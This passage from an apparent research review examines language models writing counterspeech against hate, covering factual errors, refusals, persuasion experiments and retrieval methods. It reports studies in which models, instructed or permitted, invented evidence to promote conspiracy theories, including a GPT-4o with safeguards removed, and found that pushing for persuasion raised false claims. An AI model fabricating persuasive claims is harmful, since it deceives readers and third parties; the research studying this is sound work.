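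Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues' *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (2026) describes a similar softening but does not measure it. In it, a research group at the University of California, Los Angeles reports that models are often accurate about well-documented events but tend to omit important details, avoid politically charged words and add hopeful lessons.

Nobody appears to have published comparable error rates for claims about Muslims, Jews, migrants, women and disabled people in persuasive text. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, ranks chatbots on how well they recognise antisemitism and other extremism. It gave Claude 80 points and Grok 21, according to The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*. But a chatbot could score well on this ranking and still invent statistics about Jews. The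 history tests are the nearest substitute. Those with published error rates used models from 2023 to 2025, and current models probably make fewer mistakes.

### Real differences and stereotypes

Some statistical differences between groups are real, and denying them is also an error. For example, women are underrepresented in some occupations, and a reply about discrimination at work may depend on that fact. A fairness test that rewards a model only for treating groups alike would penalise it for mentioning the difference.

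*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) presents benchmarks that test for both kinds of mistake. Each has 2,000 questions. The right answer distinguishes between groups in half of them and treats groups the same in the other half, so a model that always does one or the other fails half the test. The descriptive benchmarks contain questions with reasonably objective answers, such as which religious groups can argue for asylum in the United States. The normative benchmarks contain questions that depend on a value judgement, such as who may take part in a cultural activity without it counting as appropriation.

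The mistakes need separate scores, because training against one can cause the other. *Counterfactual invariance* means that a model gives the same answer when only the group in the question changes. This is desirable when the model is asked whom to hire, but wrong when it is asked which group has fewer members in an occupation. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) therefore uses 1,819 questions from three of these benchmarks, of which 1,121 require the model to distinguish between groups and 698 require it to treat them equally. The questions compare only black people with white people and women with men, and don't cover Muslims, Jews, migrants or disabled people.

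*Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) tests six language models with factual questions, such as "Which group has the highest crime rate in the U.S.?", and with everyday scenarios that test fairness. It also includes a proof that factuality and fairness, as it measures them, trade off against each other. The fairness measures partly reflect how evenly a model spreads its answers over groups. For example, if one of four groups has the highest rate, a model that names each group equally often is right a quarter of the time.

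The trade-off depends on treating an even spread as fair. Someone replying to a hateful post can avoid the trade-off by giving the correct rate, explaining how statisticians defined it, and pointing out that it is no reason to suspect any individual. The crime question also has no single answer until someone specifies the year and whether to count arrests or convictions. A model that learns to answer with only a group's name may do well on the test and still write misleading text.

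These benchmarks also don't test the figures that models give when they write free text, which is where most of the errors described in this section occurred. A model that correctly picks the underrepresented group from a list of options may still invent the percentage when it writes a paragraph. Testing for this would require people to check those figures separately for each group.

### Refusals and vague replies

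A model can avoid false claims by refusing to answer, or by answering without claiming much. Safety measures may encourage both. In *Is Safer Better?*, Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024) tested whether such measures weaken counterspeech. They selected 227 hateful messages from the white supremacist forum Stormfront that contained an argument, meaning at least one premise and a conclusion. Mistral 7B Instruct answered them in up to two sentences, with and without a safety prompt to "always assist with care, respect, and truth" and avoid harmful or prejudiced content. Seventeen graduate-level volunteers rated a sample of 235 different message-reply pairs on scales from 1 to 5.

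The replies scored 3.377 for cogency (the amount and logical correctness of their supporting arguments) without the safety prompt and 3.043 with it. If the prompt had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.017). The gap was widest (3.533 without the prompt, 2.778 with it) when the researchers did not tell the model which part of the message to attack. Removing the prompt hardly changed how polite and suitable the replies seemed or how safe an automatic filter rated them.

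In one example, a forum user called black people "things" with no place in the civilised world. With the safety prompt, the model called the statement harmful and unethical and ended by stressing the importance of "creating a more just and equitable society". Without the prompt, it replied that the claim had no scientific support and that civilisation depends on culture, reason and cooperation. The second reply is a better argument, but neither contains a figure or source. Bonaldi and colleagues also counted stock phrases such as "we should strive to" and "it is crucial to", and found a fairly modest imbalance, with 58.6% of them in the replies generated with the prompt.

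Replies scored around 2 out of 5 for informativeness, which covers the number and correctness of their facts, both with and without the safety prompt, and the scores differed by only 0.05. The prompt weakened the reasoning, but the replies contained few facts either way. The experiment also tested an instruction, not safety training. The researchers chose this early version of the model because it apparently had no such training. It gave unsafe responses to 64 of 113 test prompts, compared with 20 for the next version. Training that changes the model itself could have a larger or different effect than the prompt.

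Newer models almost never refuse to write counterspeech. *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (Ngueajio, Plaza-del-Arco et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Cohere's Command R7B on about 7,000 hateful messages. A search for typical refusal phrases found them only in replies from Cohere's model, to at most 0.9% of the messages in one of the two datasets. Explicit sexist insults seemed to trigger the refusals. GPT-4o mini, which never refused in this study, often did when other researchers asked it to write the hateful side of a conversation.

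The newer models also write much more. Their replies averaged between 44 and 122 words, depending on the model, dataset and instructions, while the human replies in one of the datasets averaged 25. Ngueajio and colleagues measured length, readability and tone, but did not rate the arguments or check the facts, so their study doesn't show whether the extra words add substance or just stock phrases.

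Ortu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini softened history, which suggests that models still write vaguely even where they no longer refuse. Safety training is a plausible cause, but so is the training data. Makhortykh and colleagues found moralising statements in more than half of ChatGPT's English and Russian answers, and they point out that journalism and teaching materials in the training data contain such language too. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to compare the same current model before and after safety training. They would also have to count both the checkable claims and the false ones in its replies, because a model that writes only "hatred has no place in our society" would otherwise get a perfect score for accuracy.

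## How the aim of persuading affects accuracy

Language models seem to persuade mainly by making factual claims. Vague replies avoid false claims but give readers little reason to change their minds. When people push models to persuade harder, the models usually make more factual claims and get more of them wrong. The main evidence is three experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025).

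Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK took part in these experiments, which covered 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants first rated their agreement with statements about one issue on a scale from 0 to 100. In the main groups, they then chatted with a model instructed to argue for a particular position. The average chat lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Participants then rated the statements again. The persuasive effect is the difference, in points on this scale, between the main groups' average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

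To measure accuracy, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the models' messages. GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and claims above 50 counted as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers repeated the work on 198 messages, and their scores correlated closely with GPT-4o's (r = 0.84, where 1 is the maximum). All 198 messages came from a single model, so GPT-4o's scores may have been less reliable for other models' messages.

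The issues included immigration, healthcare, education and national security. The main results combine all the issues, so they don't show whether claims about migrants were more or less accurate than claims about other topics.

### What made the models more persuasive

Each model received one of eight prompts. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible, while the others described strategies such as storytelling or appealing to the listener's moral values. The information prompt, which asked for lots of high-quality facts and evidence, was the most effective. It moved opinions by 10.60 points on average, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the basic prompt.

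Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. Fine-tuning them on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no clear difference. The researchers got better results with a reward model, which they trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one the reward model scored highest. This added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of two open Llama models. The largest gain from post-training reported in the abstract is 51%, which probably refers to the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose effect rose from about 6 points to about 9.

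Commercial models gained much less from the reward model (0.63 points on average), perhaps because the candidate replies it chose from were too similar. The developers' own training made more difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.76 points, compared with 8.62 for the August 2024 version, although both are probably the same size. Tailoring messages to the individual, a common worry about AI persuasion, added less than half a point.

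The most persuasive conditions also tended to have the highest information density, Hackenburg and colleagues' term for the number of claims made. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all conditions, and 75% among models trained by commercial developers.

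These effects come from surveys that paid people to talk to a chatbot about politics. They may be much smaller outside that setting, as the 2026 field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* suggests.

### How far accuracy fell

Overall, the checker rated 81% of the claims accurate. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the research, puts the proportion of likely misinformation at 15% to 40%, depending on the model. Accuracy usually fell in the conditions that increased persuasion.

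| Comparison | Share of accurate claims | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025), other prompts → information prompt | 78% → 62% | Up |
| GPT-4.5 in the second experiment, other prompts → information prompt | 70% → 56% | Up |
| GPT-4.5 in the third experiment, other prompts → information prompt | 82% → 72% | Up |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version → March 2025 version | Down 12.5 points | Up 3.5 points |
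| Llama models, without → with the reward model | Down 2.2 points | Up 2.3 points |
| Llama models, without → with fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | Up 4.9 points | No clear change |

Hackenburg and colleagues also looked at the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. They contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

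More persuasive models aren't always less accurate. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations made the Llama models more accurate without making them less persuasive. Among the open models given the same conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Among commercial models, however, larger ones weren't always more accurate. More than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims in the second experiment were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which was over two years older.

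### Why denser arguments contain more errors

The most likely explanation is that a model asked for more facts runs out of facts it has learned well and starts to guess. Its first few points in favour of rent control, for instance, will probably be familiar, but by the twentieth it is citing local studies and exact percentages.

The figures for GPT-4o fit this explanation. If it made 10 claims per conversation with the other prompts, at 78% accuracy, about 8 were right. If it made 25 with the information prompt, at 62% accuracy, about 15 or 16 were right. The 15 extra claims would then include roughly 8 accurate ones, which suggests that only about half of the claims the model added were accurate. This estimate is rough because the real counts were below 10 and above 25.

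Hackenburg and colleagues did not test what the models knew, so other causes are possible. The information prompt may have led GPT-4o to state the same points more precisely, and a figure such as "5.2%" is easier to get wrong than "a small minority". Asking a model for 5, 10 and 20 facts on the same issue, then checking them in order, would help distinguish these explanations.

The reward model predicted only how far a reply would move opinions, so a persuasive false reply could score higher than a less persuasive true one. The benchmarks that reward guessing have a similar flaw, but under the reward model a wrong answer can score as high as a right one.

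The results are a concern for anyone who writes prompts for counterspeech. Accuracy fell even though the information prompt asked for "high-quality" facts, much as the guidelines of anti-hate organisations ask for "credible evidence". The risk of inaccurate claims is probably greater in a page of advocacy than in a short reply.

### Persuasion that stayed accurate

Earlier conversations about conspiracy theories contained hardly any errors. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. In the treatment group, GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still present two months later.

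A professional fact-checker examined all 128 claims in a set of example conversations that covered the 11 main types of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. The sample is small, and the researchers chose conversations they considered representative. But at the 16% inaccuracy rate of the average conversation in the later UK experiments, about 20 of the claims would have been inaccurate.

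The two figures come from different checkers and scales, though this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Many of the theories were famous, such as those about the Kennedy assassination, and people have published rebuttals of them for decades. The evidence also supported the model's position. In the few cases where a participant named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MKUltra experiments on human subjects, the conversation did not significantly reduce belief.

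Rabb, Levontin and colleagues applied the method to claims about a protected group in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. In January 2025, they recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one of six such theories, including that Jewish families secretly manipulate world events and that historians have exaggerated the Holocaust. They prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to make the strongest case it could against the theory and to focus mostly on facts instead of scolding people. Among participants who discussed the theory with the model, confidence in it fell by 13.1 points more than among those who discussed working from home, and about half of the effect remained a month later.

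Rabb and colleagues report no fact-check of Claude's claims, so we can't tell whether the conversations were as accurate as those in 2024. Participants' arguments suggest that Claude couldn't rely only on well-known rebuttals. Of the distinct claims they made in support of the "Great Replacement", the theory that Jews are deliberately changing the population of the United States, 60% were each made by only one participant. Some of these claims may have been common elsewhere, but a model that has to answer many unusual claims is more likely to need a fact it never learned.

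### Whether false claims themselves persuade

Inaccurate claims might help a model to persuade, or they might just be a by-product of making more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. When they told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, its persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.157). But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points, so the test was weak. The model either did not follow much of the instruction or was already making up nearly as much without it.

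The researchers also compared conditions across each experiment and found that, after accounting for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than those with fewer. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain pointed out that the research therefore does not claim that false information persuades better than true information.

The evidence that density matters is stronger, though the UK experiments leave some doubt. Across only eight prompts, the correlation between density and persuasion was 0.76, with a plausible range of 0.05 to 0.99. The prompts also differed in ways other than the number of claims. Other research supports the link. The commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* describes a test in which a model became substantially less persuasive after researchers told it to use no factual claims. *AI out-persuades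 expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the number of claims could account for much of AI's advantage over expert human persuaders and also predicted which humans persuaded best.

The review *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, describes a study that seems to point the other way. In it, AI agents told to invent plausible statistics changed more minds in debates than standard human arguments did. But the agents' arguments were also personalised and machine-written, so the invented statistics may not explain the difference.

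Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They recruited Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. In the first two experiments, the prompt explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, it required accurate and truthful arguments. An AI system with web search scored the claims, and those below 40 out of 100 counted as false.

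| Model and instructions | False claims when arguing for the theory | False claims when arguing against it | Change in belief after arguments for | Change in belief after arguments against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, free to invent evidence | 26.5% | 11.8% | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o, free to invent evidence | 22.8% | 4.5% | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
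| Standard GPT-4o, required to be truthful | 5.9% | 4.0% | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

Requiring GPT-4o to be truthful cut the effect of its arguments for the theories by more than 60% and barely changed the effect of its arguments against them. The drop was partly because GPT-4o did not argue for the theory in 15% of the conversations, and often argued against it instead. But even when it did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as persuasive as the standard model, which could invent evidence.

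Invented evidence probably makes a case more persuasive when the conclusion is false, because there is less good evidence to use. About 91% of the theories in these experiments were false. Most of the political positions in the UK experiments had some real evidence behind them, which may be why fabrication did not increase persuasion there. The third experiment was also exploratory and used a separate group of participants, so chance or differences between the groups could explain some of the gap.

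If the same holds for claims about social groups, someone defending Muslims against a false accusation loses little persuasiveness by sticking to the truth, while a propagandist loses a lot. Consistent with this, GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence for either side but used false claims roughly five times as often when arguing for the theory as when arguing against it.

### Misleading with true facts

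An argument can be dishonest even if its claims are accurate. In Costello and colleagues' three experiments with GPT-4o, the most accurate quarter of the conversations in which the model promoted a conspiracy theory still increased belief in it by 5 to 12 points. The model could pick out suspicious facts, leave out the context, or place two true statements side by side to suggest a false conclusion.

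David Rand, a senior author on both the UK research and a large study of voters, gave the same warning in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026): "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission." A hostile web page could list only crimes that migrants really committed and still give readers a false idea of how often migrants commit crimes.

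Framing the same facts differently can also change opinions. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, gave three chatbots the same accurate information about American defence spending. One presented it neutrally, one framed it in terms of values that favoured lower spending, and one in terms of values that favoured higher spending. On average, the 336 participants' opinions shifted in the direction of their chatbot's framing, although some participants whose values clashed with that framing became more committed to their original view.

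### Telling a model to be truthful

In the experiments with GPT-4o, instructing the model to be truthful reduced the share of false claims on the conspiracy side from 22.8% to 5.9%. The model still made 12.0 substantive claims per conversation, compared with 12.6 when it was free to invent evidence. GPT-4o evidently had some ability to tell true claims from false ones, but did not use it until it was instructed to be truthful.

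The instruction had much less effect on arguments against the theories, where the share of false claims was already low and fell only from 4.5% to 4.0%. GPT-4o may have been unable to recognise the remaining errors, since it made few false claims even when it was free to invent evidence. The reason for giving the model documents is that they can supply missing facts, which an instruction cannot do.

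A model's accuracy may also depend on which side it argues for. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots that campaigned for political candidates in three countries. In all three, the models made more inaccurate claims for candidates on the right. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, that this happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. They suggest uneven knowledge in the models as an explanation. The right-wing campaigns may also have relied on weaker facts, or the checker may have been harsher on their claims.

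A single error rate for persuasive text about social groups could hide a difference in accuracy between arguments for and against a group. Immigration, like party politics, divides left from right, but a model's accuracy on parties and candidates may not carry over to its claims about migrants.

In the winter of 2025–26, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans who each held at least one of six views that most academic economists reject. One was that immigration and domestic jobs are a zero-sum trade-off. They instructed ChatGPT to change each person's mind while remaining truthful. Among participants who received no warning about bias, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.2 points on a five-point scale, and 34% abandoned it completely. Models can therefore persuade people when instructed to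 be truthful, although a change in opinion does not prove that ChatGPT was truthful.

A warning that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party cut the effect by 28%. People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more.

### What developers tell models about one-sided writing

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both companies allow one-sided writing. Their general principles leave little room for invented facts, though for different reasons.

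Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes between sincere assertions, in which Claude presents a claim as true in its own voice, and performative ones, which both sides know do not directly express Claude's views. A persuasive essay requested by a user is performative, so Claude is not lying if it argues for something it does not believe. Claude may add a caveat explaining this.

That covers the opinion in the essay, but less clearly the facts. Suppose a user asks for an essay in favour of admitting more refugees, and Claude includes an invented employment rate. The user knows the opinion may not be Claude's but will probably assume the figure is real. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid creating false impressions of the world or expressing more confidence than it has. On the most natural reading, Claude should not include the figure.

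If a user asks Claude for an invented figure, the honesty rules in its constitution do not prevent it, because the user is not being misled. The constitution says that Claude can lie to a user who asks it to without violating those rules. The restriction comes instead from the section on avoiding harm, which covers people outside the conversation. Anthropic does not want Claude to produce deceptive "artifacts", such as essays, or to help people who are trying to deceive others. An invented employment rate would be acceptable in a novel or a classroom exercise on spotting fake statistics, but not in a leaflet for voters.

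A caveat from Claude may not protect those voters, because the user can delete it before publishing the essay. The user has a reason to do so, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing an intent to persuade makes a chatbot less persuasive.

OpenAI's equivalent is the *Model Spec* (2025). According to OpenAI's summary, a model should be objective by default and not steer users with an agenda, but should be willing to "explore any topic from any perspective". A user can therefore ask for a one-sided essay. The summary also lists factual accuracy among the basic standards of competent work, so an invented statistic that the user did not request would fail that standard.

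Users and developers can override most of the guidelines in the *Model Spec*, within limits that OpenAI sets for everyone. Whether a user may ask for an invented statistic therefore depends on its purpose. Using one in fiction would clearly be acceptable, but propaganda that uses false crime figures to turn people against migrants would conflict with OpenAI's aim of preventing serious harm to users and others.

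Both sets of rules are easier to apply to deliberate invention than to ordinary hallucination. A model with no reliable signal that its figure is a guess can break the accuracy rule without being told to deceive. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version of its document that its production models did not yet fully reflect it.

Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment, which again gave the standard versions of four models permission to invent evidence, shows how far models could depart from such rules. The models were talking with people who had not asked for a one-sided case, so Anthropic's exception for persuasive essays did not apply. The constitution also bars businesses that build on Claude from telling it to "provide false information that could deceive the user".

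Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where the prompt told it to, and 40.7% of its supporting claims were false. The share of false claims was 82.1% for xAI's Grok 4 and 88.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory or refused, and 3.6% of its claims were false. Newer models may have different rates. But these four models had similar instructions and were all among the most capable of their time, so the large gap between them probably reflects how their developers trained them.

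## Finding the evidence: sources, queries and ranking

Documents can supply facts that a model never learned, but only if the knowledge base contains the right fact and the search finds it.

### What the systems search

The sources that researchers have used for counterspeech differ in authority, freshness, coverage and tone.

| Source | Authority | Freshness | Coverage | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
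| News archives | Professional editors, but many articles quote hostile speakers | Stops when the archive stops | Broad, follows events | Varies by outlet |
| Wikipedia | Open to any editor, usually with references | Depends on the date of the copy | Broad | Neutral |
| UN and EU documents | Official, easy to trace | Often slow to appear | Uneven across groups | Formal |
| Fact-checking articles | Professional, with sources listed | Quick for claims that spread widely | Only claims that somebody has checked | Dry |
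| NGO reports | Expert, but on the group's side | Varies | Common myths | Sympathetic |
| Debate forums | Nobody has to check the facts | Current | Whatever users argue about | Conversational |
| The open web | Anything from census tables to propaganda | Most current | Widest | Anything |

The 2021 system by Chung and colleagues searched two ready-made collections. Newsroom has 1.3 million news articles from 1998 to 2017, and WikiText-103 has 28,595 Wikipedia articles. Together they contain information about almost any group, but Newsroom's articles are too old to include the 2021 census.

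Wilk et al. (2025), in *Fact-based Counter Narrative Generation to Combat Hate Speech*, combined web search with a second source of background knowledge. A web search can find newer documents, but it can also find the misinformation that the reply should correct. The system in *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* avoids this risk by searching only documents from the United Nations, the EU's legal database and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, but this results in a formal, policy-oriented style that may not suit social media. The same paper describes a system that instead takes counterarguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. Those arguments probably sound more natural in a comment thread, but their accuracy depends on the users who posted them.

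Professional fact-checkers seem to prefer curated collections. In *Face the Facts! Evaluating RAG-based Pipelines for Professional Fact-Checking*, Russo, Menini and colleagues (2024) worked with about 20 fact-checkers, who said they consult fact-check databases and lists of reputable websites rather than relying on open web search.

Good curated material is scarce, however. Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026), in *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, downloaded 8,920 fact-checking articles using keywords for six groups. They read 2,398 entries and found only 427 that dealt with both a whole group and a claim that could feed hostility towards it. NGO reports had no comparable search engine, so they collected 280 pairs of a myth and its rebuttal by hand. They then wrote 213 hateful messages based on the fact-checks, of which 108 also had a suitable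 NGO rebuttal.

GPT-4o mini answered these 108 messages using the fact-check, the NGO material or both. Experts corrected the replies, and crowdworkers then rated them on a five-point scale from "no attempt made" to "very good".

| Material | Challenges the false fact | Challenges the stereotype | Promotes empathy | Discourages agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks | 3.37 | 2.57 | 1.96 | 2.88 |
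| NGO reports | 2.43 | 2.94 | 2.96 | 2.71 |
| Both | 3.46 | 3.22 | 2.91 | 3.13 |

Using both looks best, but the documents are not the only possible reason, because the model also received different writing guidelines in each condition. The fact-checkers' guidelines called for non-emotive language and the NGOs' called for empathy, so the guidelines alone could explain the gap in empathy. The researchers had also checked by hand that the documents fitted the messages, so the experiment does not show whether a search program could have found them.

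### Uneven coverage

The UN and EU collection has 32,792 documents from 2000 to 2025. A keyword search sorted them by group, with another 13,468 under human rights in general. Multiplying the number of documents for each group by their average length gives a rough estimate of how much text there is about that group.

| Group | UN documents | EU documents | Total words (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
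| Women | 8,040 | 13 | 64.7 |
| People of colour | 4,840 | 38 | 41.5 |
| Migrants | 3,784 | 61 | 34.7 |
| Disabled people | 1,718 | 20 | 17.0 |
| Jews | 178 | 29 | 1.7 |
| LGBT+ people | 164 | 22 | 1.6 |
| Muslims | 406 | 11 | 1.6 |

The UN part has 49 times as many documents under women as under LGBT+ people. There are more than twice as many documents under Muslims as under LGBT+ people, but they are so short that the amount of text for the two groups is about the same. The long EU reports narrow the gaps a little for the smallest groups, providing over a third of the text on LGBT+ people.

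A search returns its best matches even if none of them is good. This system always takes three paragraphs as evidence, even for an accusation against LGBT+ people that no document covers. A model that must use those paragraphs will either write something vague or rely on what it learned in training.

Document counts can exaggerate the problem, though. One good report may answer the most common accusations against a group, and thousands of resolutions that mention women may contain few usable facts. In a comparison with another grounded system, an LLM judge (a language model used to compare texts) preferred the UN and EU system's replies in 64% of cases for LGBT+ people but only 53% for people of colour, even though the collection has far more documents about people of colour. A better test would check whether the collection answers the most common accusations against each group.

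### How a search ranks passages

Keyword search usually relies on a formula called BM25. It gives a passage a score for each word in the query and adds up the scores. In one common version, the score for a word is:

weight × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L/A))

f is the number of times the word appears in the passage, L is the length of the passage, and A is the average length of all passages. The settings k and b are often 1.2 and 0.75. The weight is ln((N + 1)/(n + 0.5)), where N is the number of passages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Rare words count for more, each repetition adds less than the one before, and a long passage needs more matches than a short one to get the same score.

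Take the message "Muslims are invading our country" and an invented collection of 10,000 passages. Suppose that "Muslim" appears in 500 of them, "invade" in 100, "country" in 2,000 and "population" in 1,000, and that the program ignores "are" and "our" and treats "invading" and "invaded" as the same word. The weights are then 2.99, 4.60, 1.61 and 2.30. Three of the passages, all of average length, are:

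- a news story quoting a politician, with "Muslim" once, "invade" twice and "country" once
- an article on the Norman Conquest, with "invade" once and "country" once
- a census summary, with "Muslim" twice and "population" once.

In a passage of average length, a word that appears once adds its full weight to the score, and a word that appears twice adds 1.375 times its weight. The politician's speech scores 2.99 + 1.375 × 4.60 + 1.61, or 10.9. The passage on the Norman Conquest scores 6.2, and the census summary, which is the only useful passage, ranks last with 4.1.

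Searching for "Muslim population UK" ranks the census summary first. But if the summary uses "Great Britain" instead of "UK", the word "UK" adds nothing to its score, because BM25 scores only matching words.

Embedding search deals with this problem. A model turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program then compares the query's vector, q, with each passage's vector, d, using cosine similarity:

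similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the vectors. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers without clear labels, but suppose these have only two, one for Muslims in Britain and one for invasion. The hateful message is (0.8, 0.6), the politician's speech (0.6, 0.8), the Norman Conquest (0, 1) and the census summary (1, 0). All these vectors have a length of 1, so the speech scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The census summary scores 0.80 and the Norman Conquest 0.60. The irrelevant passage about the Norman Conquest has dropped to last place, but the speech is still first because it means almost the same as the message.

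A reranker typically takes a query and a passage together and gives the pair a single relevance score. Scoring millions of passages this way is too slow, so the reranker scores only the best candidates from an earlier search. It cannot recover a passage that the earlier search missed, but it can use a different query from that search. The last column below contains invented reranker scores for the counter-claim "Muslims are a small minority in Britain".

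| Passage | BM25, hateful message | BM25, "Muslim population UK" | Embedding similarity, hateful message | Reranker, counter-claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician's speech | 10.9 | 3.0 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Norman Conquest | 6.2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Census summary | 4.1 | 6.4 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

In this example, changing the query does more good than changing the method. None of the methods measures whether a passage is true.

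### The first complete system

Chung and colleagues ran into the query problem with the message "Islam is a disease". They tried keyphrases (important words and phrases) from three places.

| Origin of the keyphrases | Query | What the retrieved sentences were about |
|---|---|---|
| The hateful message | islam, disease | Whether Muslims want to "heal from the disease"; religious extremism as an infection |
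| A model trained to predict useful keyphrases | islamic law, god, christians | Submission to God under Islamic law; Christians living in the Muslim world |
| An expert's reply | tolerance, christianity, discriminating | Islam as a religion that preaches tolerance; disease not discriminating on religious grounds |

Searching with the message's own words returned more text that used the disease image. The predicted keyphrases did not return such text, but they also returned nothing that could be used to answer the insult. The expert's keyphrases worked best, but only because the expert had already decided what to say.

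The system sent its query to a search program that ranked the articles by BM25 and returned the top 25. The system then split these into sentences, scored each one for overlap with the query using ROUGE-L, and kept the best five. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of query words that appears in the sentence in the same order, with or without gaps. P is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the sentence, R is its length divided by the length of the query, and the score is 2PR/(P + R). "Do Muslims want to heal from the disease?" has eight words and shares one with the two-word query "islam, disease", so P is 1/8, R is 1/2 and the score is 0.2. A sentence on the number of Muslim doctors in British hospitals would make a much better reply, but it would score zero if it contained neither query word.

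In a small preliminary test on 48 pairs of messages and replies, annotators rated how relevant the retrieved sentences were to the hateful message, from 1 to 5. Sentences retrieved with keyphrases from the message scored 3.46, those retrieved with keyphrases from the expert's reply 2.30, and those retrieved with both 3.77. Keyphrases from the reply did badly alone because many replies, such as "Do you have any proof?", contain nothing to search for. The score of 3.46 doesn't show that hateful messages work well as queries, because a sentence that repeats the comparison to a disease is also highly relevant to "Islam is a disease". To test that, the annotators would have needed to rate whether a sentence could help to rebut the message, not how relevant it was.

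Chung and colleagues used the combined query to find evidence for the expert replies in CONAN, and fine-tuned models on the message, the five sentences and the reply. A live system has no expert reply to take keyphrases from, so they trained the keyphrase model to supply them. They left out replies shorter than ten words because these rarely contain anything worth searching for.

Adding predicted keyphrases to the query made the replies less repetitive but hardly any closer to the expert's replies. BLEU-2, which measures overlap in words and word pairs with the expert's reply, was 0.082 when the query came from the message alone and 0.085 when it also included predicted keyphrases. It was 0.166 when the query included keyphrases from the expert's reply, and 0.045 for GPT-2 without evidence.

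All this evidence was "silver", meaning that a program had matched it to existing replies. For a "gold" test set, an expert wrote replies to 50 anti-Muslim messages and 144 messages against women, Jews and other groups, using sentences retrieved for each message as much as possible. This ensured that the evidence in the set was usable. Three experts from the NGO Stop Hate UK used a 1-to-5 scale to rate 1,164 generated replies to these messages.

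| Model | Target of the message | Suitable | Informative | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without evidence | Muslims | 2.67 | 2.16 | 4.10 |
| GPT-2 with evidence | Muslims | 3.02 | 2.35 | 4.33 |
| XNLG with evidence | Muslims | 1.43 | 3.88 | 2.12 |
| GPT-2 without evidence | Other groups | 2.26 | 1.92 | 4.24 |
| GPT-2 with evidence | Other groups | 2.51 | 2.29 | 4.21 |
| XNLG with evidence | Other groups | 1.88 | 4.10 | 2.79 |

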